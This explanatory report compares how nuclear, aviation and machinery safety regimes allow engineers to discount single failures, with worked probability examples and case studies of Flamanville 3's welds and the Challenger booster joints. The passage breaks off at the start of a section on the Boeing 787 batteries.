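Successive expert groups reviewed the structural integrity of Sizewell B, and ONR's principles still contain their recommendations. The target margin of 2 comes from studies done for the public inquiry into the station. The safety case had two parts. In "achievement of integrity", the operator argued that it had built the vessel to an established code, with extra measures for design, materials and inspection. In "demonstration of integrity", it argued that the vessel could tolerate any crack that a qualified inspection might have missed. The main reason for the second argument is that it could still hold if something had gone wrong in the factory.

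The vessel and similar parts became known as "incredibility of failure" components. *The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* (Bullough, Burdekin and colleagues, 2001) presents a technical advisory group's findings on how to argue that a component's failure is incredible. It defines an incredible failure as one that happens less than once in 10 million years. Conventional pressure vessels had a demonstrated failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 a year, so a nuclear operator has to argue that its vessel's failure rate is 100 times lower than the record can demonstrate.

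To bridge that gap, the group favoured a case with several "legs", each a conceptually different kind of argument. Bullough and colleagues call this conceptual defence in depth. There is no physical backup if the vessel bursts, but the claim that it will not burst rests on several arguments and can still hold if one of them fails. To quantify the case, an analyst estimates the probability of failure from each leg, using only the information in that leg, and then combines the estimates.

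One way to combine them is to give each leg a score called Worth and add up the scores. A total above 7 corresponds to less than 1 failure in 10 million years, so a point of Worth is in effect a factor of 10. If leg $i$ contributes a factor $p_i$, then

$$W_i = -\log_{10} p_i, \qquad W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_n = -\log_{10}(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n).$$

Adding Worth is therefore the same as multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the legs are independent or if each $p_i$ already accounts for the others. Suppose the record of conventional vessels gets 5 points and two further arguments, one from material tests and one from inspection, get 1 point each, for a total of 7. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 20 chance that a single mistake, such as a wrong assumption about the steel, undermines both further arguments. Together they then contribute a factor of about 0.06 instead of 0.01, and the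 total falls to about 6.2. The estimated failure rate is six times higher, although each argument looks as strong as before.

Estimating each leg from its own information prevents an analyst from counting the same evidence twice, but the legs can still share a mistake, so ONR's inspectors also look for common causes. These may be harder to detect in arguments than in physical defences, because two calculations may share an assumption that neither analyst wrote down, while a power cable shared by two pumps is visible.

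ONR also considers some arguments too weak to rely on heavily. One is "leak before break", the claim that a crack would grow through the wall and cause a detectable leak before the pipe broke. The recorded incidents at water-cooled reactors give this some support, since cracks that grew through the walls of cooling pipes stayed stable until somebody found the leak. But those pipes were under normal loads, and a crack that is stable under those loads might not be stable in an accident. ONR accepts leak before break as a supporting argument but not as the main one. One reason is that an operator who plans for a leaking crack has partly conceded that the part may fail.

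Vendors of foreign reactor designs have since had to meet these expectations. *Developments in Structural Integrity Safety Cases for Highest Reliability Components*, written almost 15 years after Bullough and colleagues' paper, notes that the demonstration could be burdensome for a vendor whose design is already established. The vendor may have to commit to extra inspections and material tests, tighter specifications for the steel, or even changes to the design.

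### Why cost cannot make up a shortfall

ONR does not let an operator use ALARP, the rule on disproportionate cost, to argue that an almost complete case for a vessel should be accepted because completing it would cost far more than the improvement is worth. An inspector first judges the minimum set of conditions that make it plausible to discount the failure at all. ALARP applies only to improvements beyond that minimum.

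The rule makes sense because an ALARP argument needs a credible estimate of the remaining risk. Suppose an operator has no toughness data for one of its vessel welds, and getting the data would cost £50 million. To show that this cost is disproportionate, the operator has to say how much risk remains without the data. If it answers that the risk is tiny because the vessel will not burst, it has assumed what the data was supposed to help show. An operator with adequate evidence already has a credible estimate, so it can sensibly ask whether one more inspection is worth the money.

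ONR is generally more flexible about existing plant, and it accepts that inspectors may sometimes have to rely on ALARP arguments for old structures with known deterioration. But it states no such exception for a case that discounts gross failure, where an operator that cannot make adequate arrangements has to stop running the plant. ONR publishes no checklist for the minimum, and inspectors judge it case by case. This is a weakness, because an operator cannot know in advance exactly what the minimum is, and an outsider cannot easily check whether inspectors apply it consistently.

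### Practical elimination

International guidance uses a different term for a closely related idea, and nuclear engineers have spoken of "practically eliminating" certain accidents since the early 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, gives its current recommendations in *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024). The recommendations cover accidents that could release a large amount of radioactive material, or release it too early for people nearby to take protective action.

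A designer can show that such an accident is practically eliminated in two ways. The IAEA prefers a demonstration that the accident is physically impossible, though few accidents meet this standard. In many water-cooled reactors, for example, a rise in power changes conditions in the core in a way that pushes the power back down. If this holds under every possible combination of conditions, a runaway increase is physically impossible. The designer may not rely on operators acting correctly or on equipment that has to switch on.

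The alternative is to show, with a high level of confidence, that the accident is extremely unlikely. The confidence is a separate requirement, so a calculated rate of 1 in a billion a year would not be enough if the model behind it had a 10% chance of being badly wrong. The IAEA does not let a designer base the case on meeting a probability target. Calculated probabilities support the engineering analysis, and a low chance of the core melting is no reason to stop protecting the containment building against a melted core.

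The argument that a reactor vessel will not burst has to take this second route, since no law of nature prevents a burst. The IAEA asks for high quality at every stage of the vessel's life, and its more detailed requirements closely resemble the British ones: as few defects as possible, tolerance of defects, knowledge of how they grow, and inspection throughout. It notes that some countries use other terms for the same demonstration, including "incredibility of failure" and "break preclusion".

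British and international practice differ more in how they treat the claim than in the evidence they require for it. In Britain, an operator asks to discount a failure and the regulator reluctantly considers the request. Under the IAEA standards, designers must demonstrate the "practical elimination" of every accident that would have unacceptable consequences and that nobody could reasonably mitigate. If designers can mitigate an accident, they should do so and show that the mitigation works. Some accidents in which a melted core slowly erodes the concrete under the reactor fall into this group. The IAEA also expects the authorities to have emergency plans even for accidents that a designer has shown, with high confidence, will not happen.

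### The steam-line welds at Flamanville 3

The French reactor Flamanville 3 is a well-documented case of an operator losing the right to discount a failure. The operator, the electricity company EDF, was building an EPR, a large pressurised water reactor. Four main steam lines carry steam from its steam generators to the turbine. Each line passes through the two walls of the containment building and has two welds in the narrow space between them. These eight welds are hard to reach.

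EDF chose to apply break preclusion to the steam lines, which meant making them to such a high standard that a break would be "highly improbable" and the reactor would need no provisions for dealing with one. ASN's *Deviations affecting the welds on the main steam lines* (2019), a technical notice from the French nuclear safety authority, points out that this was optional, since EDF could have designed a defence against a break. Break preclusion is unavoidable for the reactor vessel because nobody knows how to build a defence against a burst. The government decree that authorised the reactor in April 2007 included break preclusion for the steam lines, which made it a legal condition. In Britain, break preclusion would probably not have been enough, since ONR says that an operator who discounts gross failure usually has to go further.

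EDF itself had proposed the higher standard, and manufacturers had met equivalent standards on EPRs abroad and on earlier French reactors. At Flamanville, EDF's manufacturer Framatome never passed the extra requirements on to the pipe supplier, which worked to the ordinary industry code. According to ASN, the supplier also departed from parts of that code. It used an unsuitable filler metal and did not fully qualify its welding procedure. Errors in the acceptance tests made the metal look better than it was. The supplier also made its sample welds late and under conditions that did not match those of the real welds.

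Those samples mattered because nobody can measure a weld's toughness directly without destroying it. A manufacturer makes a sample under the same conditions, breaks it, and infers that the real weld is similar. When EDF had samples and full-size replicas tested, their toughness varied widely. It was below the break preclusion requirement and sometimes below what the ordinary code required. The metal also became more brittle with age than the designers had allowed for, and ASN had seen no satisfactory explanation.

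ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor* (2019), a letter from the authority's chairman to EDF's, recounts the argument over what to do, which lasted more than a year. In February 2018 ASN asked EDF to look into repairing the welds, and in October it said it preferred repair. In December EDF proposed to leave the welds alone and run a test programme to show that a break was still highly improbable. ASN's expert committee considered this proposal in April 2019 and thought that EDF should either repair the welds or give up break preclusion and modify the reactor to cope with a break, according to ASN's *Flamanville EPR reactor*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that France's technical safety institute, IRSN, also advised EDF to repair the welds rather than try to justify them.

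On 7 June 2019, EDF made a new proposal to start the reactor in 2020 and repair the welds in 2024. According to EDF's *The Group, its strategy and activities*, the company maintained that starting up before repairing the welds posed no safety risk, because it had demonstrated the integrity of the lines. EDF also told the authority that it had considered abandoning break preclusion and found this was not technically feasible.

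ASN replied on 19 June that the deviations were too numerous and too serious for a break to count as highly improbable. EDF had given no reason, such as lower loads on the pipes, to think that the years before the repair would be less dangerous than later ones. The reactor's safety case would therefore have to include a break from the first day. But engineers had never studied a break in that space, which is full of other pipes and cables. The escaping steam could damage them, and the break would probably also damage a valve that the plant would need to close on the neighbouring steam generator. The sudden loss of steam could overcool the reactor, raising its power enough to damage the fuel.

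Even the timetable did not clearly favour EDF's plan, because ASN saw no guarantee that the new studies would succeed or take less time than the repair. EDF would also need the government to change the 2007 decree. The letter was formally an opinion that EDF had requested, and it did not rule out the plan. But it ended the plan in practice by stating that repair before start-up remained "the baseline solution".

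### When the premises fail before the part does

None of the eight welds had broken, and ASN did not claim that any would. EDF may have been right that they were strong enough. But the safety case assumed that the welds met a particular standard, and they did not. Doubt about the welds would only have weakened the case if there had been another line of protection in case the pipes broke. There was none, so the doubt removed the only reason for leaving a break out of the analysis.

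A poorly controlled process produced both the welds and the samples meant to show their quality, so the welds and the evidence about them were defective for much the same reason. EDF could run more tests afterwards, but only on replicas, and the relevance of those tests depended on knowing how the supplier had made the originals. ASN doubted that anyone could still establish the properties of the real welds with much confidence. The failure to pass on the requirements was also a common cause, because it affected all eight welds.

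An operator who has left out a feasible defence can often add it later, but EDF's choice had become very hard to reverse. Its engineers had laid out the building on the assumption that the steam lines would not break, and nobody had analysed what a break would do there. When the assumption failed, EDF said that the defence it could once have included was no longer technically possible. An operator deciding whether to discount a failure should consider that it may be unable to add a defence by the time it needs one.

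The system partly worked, because EDF had turned "highly improbable" into specific requirements for the metal, and tests could show before the reactor started whether the metal met them. But the deviations were discovered late. ASN notes that EDF and its contractors often dealt with them only after the pipe sections were complete, and that ASN and IRSN found some of them in 2018 while reviewing EDF's file.

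In July 2019 EDF announced that the reactor would not be ready before the end of 2022, a three-year delay, Nuclear Engineering International reported. EDF had already decided to repair more than 50 other welds on the main steam lines, but the eight between the containment walls were by far the most complex and costly to repair. If ASN rejected EDF's preferred repair method, the alternative would add €400 million and delay the start of operations to 2024, according to the magazine's *Weld repairs at Flamanville 3*.

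## What do aviation and machinery standards allow when one failure could be fatal?

Aviation regulators would not let a manufacturer make EDF's choice for most of an airliner's systems. The manufacturer must assume that any single part of a system will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. There are exceptions for parts that can't have a backup, such as the discs inside a jet engine. Standards for factory machinery also assume that parts fail, but they let designers leave out many more faults, often without outside approval.

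### Two tests for aircraft systems

Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations covers an airliner's systems, such as its flight controls, hydraulics and electrical power. It requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and that it not result from a single failure.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains these terms in its guidance to manufacturers. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. It is extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen during the whole operating life of every aeroplane of that type. The guidance puts this at about 1 in a billion per flight hour, the last step on a scale that ties probability to severity:

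| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | about 1 in a billion |

The figure of 1 in a billion comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about 1 per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from aircraft systems. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the allowance equally:

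$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

So the figure is a share of a risk budget and was not derived from what parts can achieve. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, a total of 75 million hours. A failure with a probability exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of happening somewhere in the fleet during that time. If all 100 failures were at the limit, the fleet would suffer seven or eight catastrophic accidents on average. The FAA says that its figures are not targets for accident rates, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed by these methods have been acceptably safe in service.

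Those methods include the single-failure test, which applies however unlikely the failure is. A manufacturer cannot justify leaving out a backup valve by calculating that the first valve will fail only once in 10 billion hours. British regulators originally set no numerical limit for catastrophic failures on Concorde, because they thought no single failure should foreseeably cause one. When they later adopted a limit of 1 in a billion, they did not let manufacturers use it to excuse a single failure that could be catastrophic.

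The main reason to ignore the calculated probability is that it may be wrong. The FAA warns that data on failure rates are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. If a part has a backup, operators usually discover such an error without serious harm, as in the earlier power-plant example, but if it has none, the first sign of the error may be a crash.

Until 2024, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equipment, systems, and installations* contained only the probability test for airliner systems. The single-failure test was already long-standing practice, based on FAA guidance that one failure should not be catastrophic, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added it to the rule. The European counterpart, CS 25.1309, sets the same two tests and differs mostly in wording and in its treatment of hidden failures. For light aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations still requires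 only that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable.

### What counts as a single failure

Two failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If a leak could disable both hydraulic pumps, for example, the FAA treats the loss of both as a single failure.

Software makes independence difficult to show, because identical computers running the same program can all make the same mistake. Since nobody can test every state of a complex system, the FAA accepts "development assurance" instead of exhaustive testing. This means planned checks that engineers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, the design and its implementation. The checks have to be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. The manufacturer also has to verify that the design limits the effects of faults, so good development practice does not replace fail-safe design.

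A backup that has already failed without anyone noticing is no protection, since one further failure is then enough. The 2024 rule covers this combination. The manufacturer must first show that it would be impractical to design the problem out, for instance by adding a monitor. It must then limit both the chance that the hidden failure is present and the chance that the remaining part fails. In an example from the FAA's guidance, the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed, so the remaining part may fail only about once in a million flight hours:

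$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9}.$$

The manufacturer can control the first of these numbers through inspection. If a backup fails once in a million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is broken when needed is at most about 1 in 1,000. But frequent checks cannot make up for a very unreliable main part, because once the backup has failed, the chance of catastrophe must still be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

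A manufacturer can also rely on the pilots to deal with a failure, but it has to verify that the aircraft would warn them, that they would recognise the warning, and that they could reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA does not think anyone can put a useful probability on pilot error, so the manufacturer cannot assume in its calculations that pilots will respond correctly, for example, 99 times in 100. If the pilots could not reliably do what the safety analysis assumes, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

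### When a manufacturer may still discount a failure

The FAA lets manufacturers discount a single failure in a system if "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that the failure would not occur. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to reach this judgement, and they need the FAA to accept it. The FAA also makes an allowance for a single failure that would be catastrophic only in conditions that are extremely remote.

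This test is demanding, because one well-informed person with a serious doubt would seem to be enough to defeat the claim. It also excludes the argument that developers of a new technology would find easiest to make, that their model gives a very low probability of failure. But experienced people can all be wrong. The test works best for mechanisms that engineers have understood for decades. Few people have relevant experience with a new technology, so their agreement means less.

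### Parts that nobody can back up

Regulators cannot require a backup for an aircraft's wing, so separate rules cover the aircraft's structure. Under the usual approach, called damage tolerance, engineers assume that cracks will appear and show that inspectors will find them before the structure fails.

Damage tolerance does not work well for landing gear because the steel is so strong and heavily loaded that a crack may become dangerous while it is still too small to find reliably. Manufacturers therefore commonly use a safe life, meaning operators retire the part before cracks are likely to form. Suppose a landing-gear leg survives 100,000 simulated landings. The manufacturer might divide by five to allow for variation between legs, and require operators to scrap each leg after 20,000 landings even if it looks perfect.

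The exception for structure does not cover every structural part of a system. The FAA says that passing the damage-tolerance evaluation does not by itself justify assuming that such a part will not fail, because parts also break for reasons the evaluation does not cover. This limit does not apply to the main structural elements of the landing gear or to the control surfaces on the tail and wings. The maker of a rod that moves a control surface would normally still have to show that the aircraft could survive the rod breaking.

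The heavy discs that hold a jet engine's blades spin thousands of times a minute. If a disc bursts, its fragments can go through the engine casing and into the fuselage, because a casing strong enough to stop them would be too heavy to fly. For most failures with such hazardous effects, the manufacturer has to predict a rate no higher than "extremely remote", between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per engine flight hour. For certain single parts, the Code of Federal Regulations states that failure "cannot be sensibly estimated in numerical terms". The manufacturer may instead rely on prescribed integrity requirements, which cover materials, rotor strength at excessive speed, and limits on the life of parts.

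The manufacturer must state in its safety analysis each case where it relies on these requirements. Rolls-Royce asked the FAA to match Europe's engine rule, CS-E 510, by requiring manufacturers to identify clearly any part whose failure could be hazardous, and the FAA agreed (Federal Register, 2007). Similar rules apply to propellers, and the Code of Federal Regulations gives blades as an example of a part whose failure rate nobody can sensibly estimate.

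Dropping the numerical target for some of the worst failures makes sense, because a number with little evidence behind it would be worse than none. If a manufacturer could satisfy the rule by calculating that a disc will burst once in a billion hours, it would have a reason to refine the calculation instead of making the disc safer.

The airframe manufacturer still has to plan for a burst disc, even though the engine manufacturer relies on the disc not bursting. The single-failure test does not cover this event, but a separate rule requires design precautions to minimise the hazard. Engineers can, for example, route hydraulic lines so that one fragment is unlikely to cut all of them.

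Helicopters can rely less on such precautions. Two engines can back each other up, but both drive the same main rotor, and the helicopter cannot fly if the rotor comes off. American and European rules therefore define "critical parts" as those whose failure could be catastrophic and whose important characteristics the manufacturer has to control. For a rotor shaft, these characteristics might include the hardness of the steel and the smoothness of a curved surface where stress is high. The manufacturer has to list the critical parts, identify the processes that affect those characteristics, and control any change to them.

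### What replaces the missing backup

American rules require three plans for a life-limited engine part. The engineering plan shows that the manufacturer understands the loads, temperatures and material well enough to set a retirement life. The manufacturing plan specifies how to make every part with the properties assumed in the engineering plan. The service management plan sets out how operators must maintain the part and which repairs they may make.

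Each measure protects against something different, and each has gaps:

| Measure | What it protects against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled manufacture | Impurities, machining damage, wrong heat treatment | Defects that the factory's tests cannot find |
| Retirement life | Fatigue in a part that started out sound | Parts with an early defect, or with heavier loads than expected |
| Inspection | Cracks and damage that appear in service | Cracks that are hidden, or that grow to failure between inspections |
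| Traceability | Further failures among parts that share a defect | The first failure |

Traceability means each part has a serial number linked to records of its material, manufacture and use. If inspectors find a defective disc, the manufacturer can identify which others came from the same batch of metal and ask operators to remove them. Without those records, operators might have to ground every aircraft of the type, or keep flying while they looked for other defective discs.

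These measures can share a mistake. A retirement life and an inspection interval both depend on estimates of the loads that a part will carry, and fatigue is very sensitive to load. A common approximation is that the number of load cycles a part survives, $N$, falls with a power $m$ of the stress $S$. If $m$ is 5 and the stress is 20% higher than the designers assumed, then

$$\frac{N_{\text{actual}}}{N_{\text{assumed}}} = \left(\frac{S_{\text{assumed}}}{S_{\text{actual}}}\right)^{m} = \left(\frac{1}{1.2}\right)^{5} \approx 0.4.$$

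The landing-gear leg that survived 100,000 landings in tests would then survive only about 40,000 in service. Scrapping it after 20,000 would leave a factor of two rather than five to cover the variation between legs. If the loads on other parts were wrong by the same amount, inspectors would also find cracks too late more often, because the cracks would grow faster than planned. An error in the loads therefore weakens two of the measures at once, and perfect manufacturing would not correct it.

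Much of this resembles the evidence that ONR expects for a reactor vessel. Aircraft parts have the advantage of being replaceable. Engineers can cut up retired discs to see how they have aged, then shorten the permitted life of those still flying. A reactor operator can test samples of the vessel's steel but cannot practically cut up the vessel and install another. Even with this advantage, discs and helicopter rotor parts have broken in service, sometimes fatally.

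### Fault exclusion in machinery

Machine builders often face the same problem on a smaller scale. *How to design safe machine control systems* (Hedberg, Söderberg and Tegehall, 2011) describes the requirement in the European Union's Machinery Directive that a fault in a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. Read literally, this requirement makes no exception for unlikely faults, but the technical standards that designers use in practice do.

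The main standard for the safety functions of machine controls is ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It rates these functions on five performance levels, from a to e. At level e, the highest, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. The standard also describes several architectures, or "categories". In categories 3 and 4, a single fault must not disable the safety function, so designers usually have to duplicate parts.

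Fault exclusion lets a designer leave a particular fault out of the analysis. A 2010 American technical report, quoted in Control Engineering's *Machine Safety*, defines it as eliminating a specific failure from consideration because its probability is low relative to the performance the system needs. The report allows exclusion if the fault is improbable, or if established engineering practice or the application's technical requirements support it. ISO's grounds are similar. The American report also envisages exclusion where a fault is extremely unlikely and detecting it during operation would involve "undue economic costs". The FAA would not accept low probability or the cost of detection as a reason to exclude a single failure that could bring down an airliner.

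The designer has to justify each exclusion in the technical documentation. To help with this, the second part of the standard lists common faults and the conditions under which designers may exclude them. The new draft of that part, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), has these entries among others:

| Fault | May the designer exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Fracture of a mechanical part | Yes, with carefully selected material, generous dimensions, suitable manufacture and treatment, and proper lubrication, for a specified lifetime |
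| Bursting of a pneumatic valve's housing | Yes, if construction, dimensions and installation follow good engineering practice |
| Change in a pneumatic valve's leakage over a long period of use | No |

The lists make exclusions more consistent, since a designer who departs from them has to explain why. They also stop designers from treating a good record as grounds for excluding every fault, because even a "well-tried" component, one with a suitable history or design for safety use, may have faults that nobody can exclude. But the conditions are vague. The draft states that words such as "robust" and "sufficient" do not stand for particular values, so two designers could follow the same entry and disagree about whether a part is strong enough.

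### What the new editions change

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the new edition of the standard's first part, includes a section on fault exclusion in its requirements for designing a safety function. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a commentary from Germany's statutory accident insurers, the most important change in this area is that a subsystem, such as the sensors or the logic, may not reach the highest performance level, e, through fault exclusions alone. Previously, this restriction appeared only in a separate technical report.

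The 2023 edition makes it a requirement, where it was previously only a comment, that complex components cannot count as well-tried. It also clarifies category 4, in which even a build-up of undetected faults must not disable the safety function. Designers need not include undetected failures that are conceivable in theory but irrelevant in practice, provided they document and verify this judgement. DGUV also notes that the edition's software section contains no requirements specific to software that uses AI.

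The 2026 draft of the second part is mostly a reorganisation. It moves the general rules on validation to the first part and adds a section on how to apply safety principles and fault exclusions. It also adds material on errors in data transmission and on "soft errors", in which something such as stray radiation changes a value in memory without damaging the hardware. ISO does not list any loosening of the duty to justify fault exclusions among the main changes, though the text could still change before publication.

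### An example: the guard switch

Some machines have a hinged guard over their moving parts, with a metal tongue that slides into a switch on the frame when the guard closes. Opening the guard pulls the tongue out, which opens two electrical contacts in the switch and stops the machine. But if the tongue snaps off and stays in the switch, both contacts remain closed, and the machine can run with the guard open. The second contact does not help, because both depend on the same tongue.

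The designer might want to exclude breakage of the tongue under the draft's entry for the fracture of a mechanical part. The designer could argue that the tongue is made of suitable steel and is several times stronger than it needs to be, that a separate stop takes the force when someone slams the guard, and that the factory will replace the tongue after a set number of uses. The exclusion would be justified only if the maintenance instructions included the replacement and the installer aligned the guard properly.

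Some invented numbers show how much depends on the exclusion. Suppose that the tongue breaks in the dangerous way once in 2 million hours, and that the contacts and wiring together fail dangerously once in 50 million hours. The total rate is

$$5 \times 10^{-7} + 2 \times 10^{-8} = 5.2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

which is too high for level e, where the limit is $10^{-7}$. If the designer excludes breakage, the first term disappears and the rate falls to $2 \times 10^{-8}$, well within the limit. The calculated rate is now 26 times lower, although the switch is exactly the same.

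Under the 2023 edition, the designer could not claim level e based on the exclusion alone. The duplicated contacts add little support for the claim, because they cannot stop the machine while the broken tongue holds them closed.

A better solution is to add a second switch with its own tongue. Each time somebody opens the guard, the control system compares the two switches. If only one has responded, it keeps the machine stopped, so a broken tongue is detected before the other is likely to break. Both tongues could still break from a common cause, such as a guard that sags on its hinges and bends them. If 2% of breakages affected both, the tongues would contribute $0.02 \times 5 \times 10^{-7} = 10^{-8}$ per hour. Adding the earlier figure for contacts and wiring gives about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which meets the limit without excluding breakage. The designer could reduce this risk further by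 making the second switch magnetic, with no tongue to bend.

The restriction at level e is easy to defend because a second switch is cheap compared with most machines. A similar rule for engine discs would be much harder to defend, because nobody can build an engine with a spare disc that takes over when the first one bursts.

### Who has to agree

The standards differ in how readily they allow anyone to discount a failure, and in who makes the decision:

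| Setting | Is discounting allowed? | Main grounds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems | Almost never for a catastrophic single failure | No informed person would think it could happen | Aviation authority |
| Engine discs, safe-life structure and critical rotor parts | Yes, where a backup is impractical | Prescribed controls on design, manufacture and service | Aviation authority |
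| Reactor vessels and similar parts | Yes, under strict conditions | Several different kinds of evidence | Nuclear regulator reviews the operator's case |
| Machine controls, levels a to d | Yes, for particular faults | Low probability, engineering practice or technical requirements | Usually the manufacturer |
| Machine controls, level e | Yes, but a subsystem cannot rely on exclusions alone | The same, with other protection | Usually the manufacturer |

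The FAA authorises other people to make some findings on its behalf, and some of them work for the manufacturer, so an aviation authority's approval is not always fully independent. But the manufacturer still has to present its case to someone who has the authority to refuse it.

Most machine builders in Europe assess their own products. For certain types of machinery, they may have to involve a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a government to check compliance. This lighter approach is reasonable to some extent, since a faulty guard usually endangers one or two workers rather than hundreds of passengers. But the company that saves money by leaving out a second switch also decides whether its reasons for doing so are good enough. In many cases, nobody outside the company will read those reasons unless a worker is hurt.

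## What has happened when a failure assumed away did occur?

Accident investigators are sometimes the first outsiders to study why people discounted a failure. In each of the four cases below, people operated a machine partly because they believed a certain failure would not happen, or would stop before it did serious harm. The investigations show why people believed this and what warnings they had.

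### The shuttle's booster joints

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments to keep burning gas in, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. If the first O-ring leaked, the second was supposed to seal the joint.

NASA kept a critical items list for parts like these. Engineers worked out how each part could fail and what would follow, then listed the critical failures. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), each entry included a "rationale for retention", a written argument for keeping the part. NASA labelled a part "Criticality 1" if its total failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew and it had no backup, and "Criticality 1R" if it had one. The rationale for a Criticality 1 part was in effect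 a safety case for discounting its failure.

Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joint tighter. In a 1977 test the joint opened instead, which could leave the second O-ring out of contact with the metal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected repeatedly, and in a January 1979 memo they called Thiokol's view of the design "completely unacceptable". NASA still listed the joint as 1R in 1980, although it acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify that the second O-ring would work as a backup once pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. Marshall changed the label to Criticality 1 in December 1982.

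The new rationale relied on pressure tests, leak checks, test firings and the record of the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with one O-ring in each joint. More than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure. But on the Titan, tightly fitting insulation kept most of the gas away from the O-ring, while the shuttle's O-rings had to hold the pressure themselves. Thiokol had also lengthened part of the shuttle's joint to make room for the backup O-ring, and the longer part bent more easily than the Titan's.

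NASA's rules required most shuttle systems to survive a failure and still end the mission safely, so the joint now needed a waiver. The Presidential Commission found that the shuttle programme manager, Glynn Lunney, approved the new label after a phone call with the booster manager, without a control board meeting. Headquarters signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch.

Lunney told the Presidential Commission that he had still expected both seals to work unless the parts' dimensions happened to combine badly. Other managers thought much the same, and some documents kept the 1R label for years. NASA had formally accepted that the joint had no dependable backup, but the people deciding whether to fly were still counting on one, which probably made the waiver easier to sign.

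### How NASA came to accept the damage

The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into one of them. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. The margin was about 5%, while ONR looks for a factor of two for cracks in a reactor vessel.

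In April 1985, the first of two O-rings in a space shuttle booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches to hot gas, nearly double the maximum Thiokol had calculated. The calculation assumed that the first O-ring would seal, and this one never did. The second O-ring held, though gas had damaged it too. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, imposed a "launch constraint", meaning that NASA should not fly until it had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for every later flight.

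Mulloy's reason was that the pre-launch leak check had used too little air pressure, so putty could hide an O-ring that was not sealing. NASA was already raising the pressure, which gave better evidence that the O-ring could seal. But the higher pressure also made damage to the O-ring more likely, because it blew holes in the putty that hot gas could pass through. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with erosion or escaping gas went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

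Cold was another problem. Thiokol compressed pieces of O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, to imitate the joint opening at ignition. At 38°C the rubber stayed in contact with the plates. At 24°C it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 10°C it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his management that if the first O-ring in a joint between segments failed, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. The next month, Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical", and that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a solution.

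The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern. They had left out the flights without damage. The full record for the joints between segments looks different:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 17°C or below | 4 | 4 |
| 19°C or above | 20 | 3 |

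If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

$$\frac{7}{24} \times \frac{6}{23} \times \frac{5}{22} \times \frac{4}{21} \approx 0.003,$$

or about 1 in 300. Challenger launched with its joints at about −1°C, some 12 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. A joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

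Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Richard Feynman noted that the higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

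The flight record could not have settled this disagreement before the accident. If the engineers were right that the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA still had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, so those successes were weak evidence for either side. The loss on the 25th flight strongly favored the engineers' estimate, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% if the risk is 1 in 100 and about 1 in 4,000 if it is 1 in 100,000.

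NASA did not fly another shuttle until September 1988. By then it had redesigned the joint with a metal lip to stop it from opening, a third O-ring, and heaters.

### The batteries on the Boeing 787

The Boeing 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries of the same design, each with eight cells. If a cell gets too hot, reactions inside it can heat it further until it vents smoke and flammable liquid. The FAA decided its existing battery rules did not cover this technology properly, so in 2007 it added nine special conditions. One required the design to prevent self-sustaining rises in temperature or pressure.

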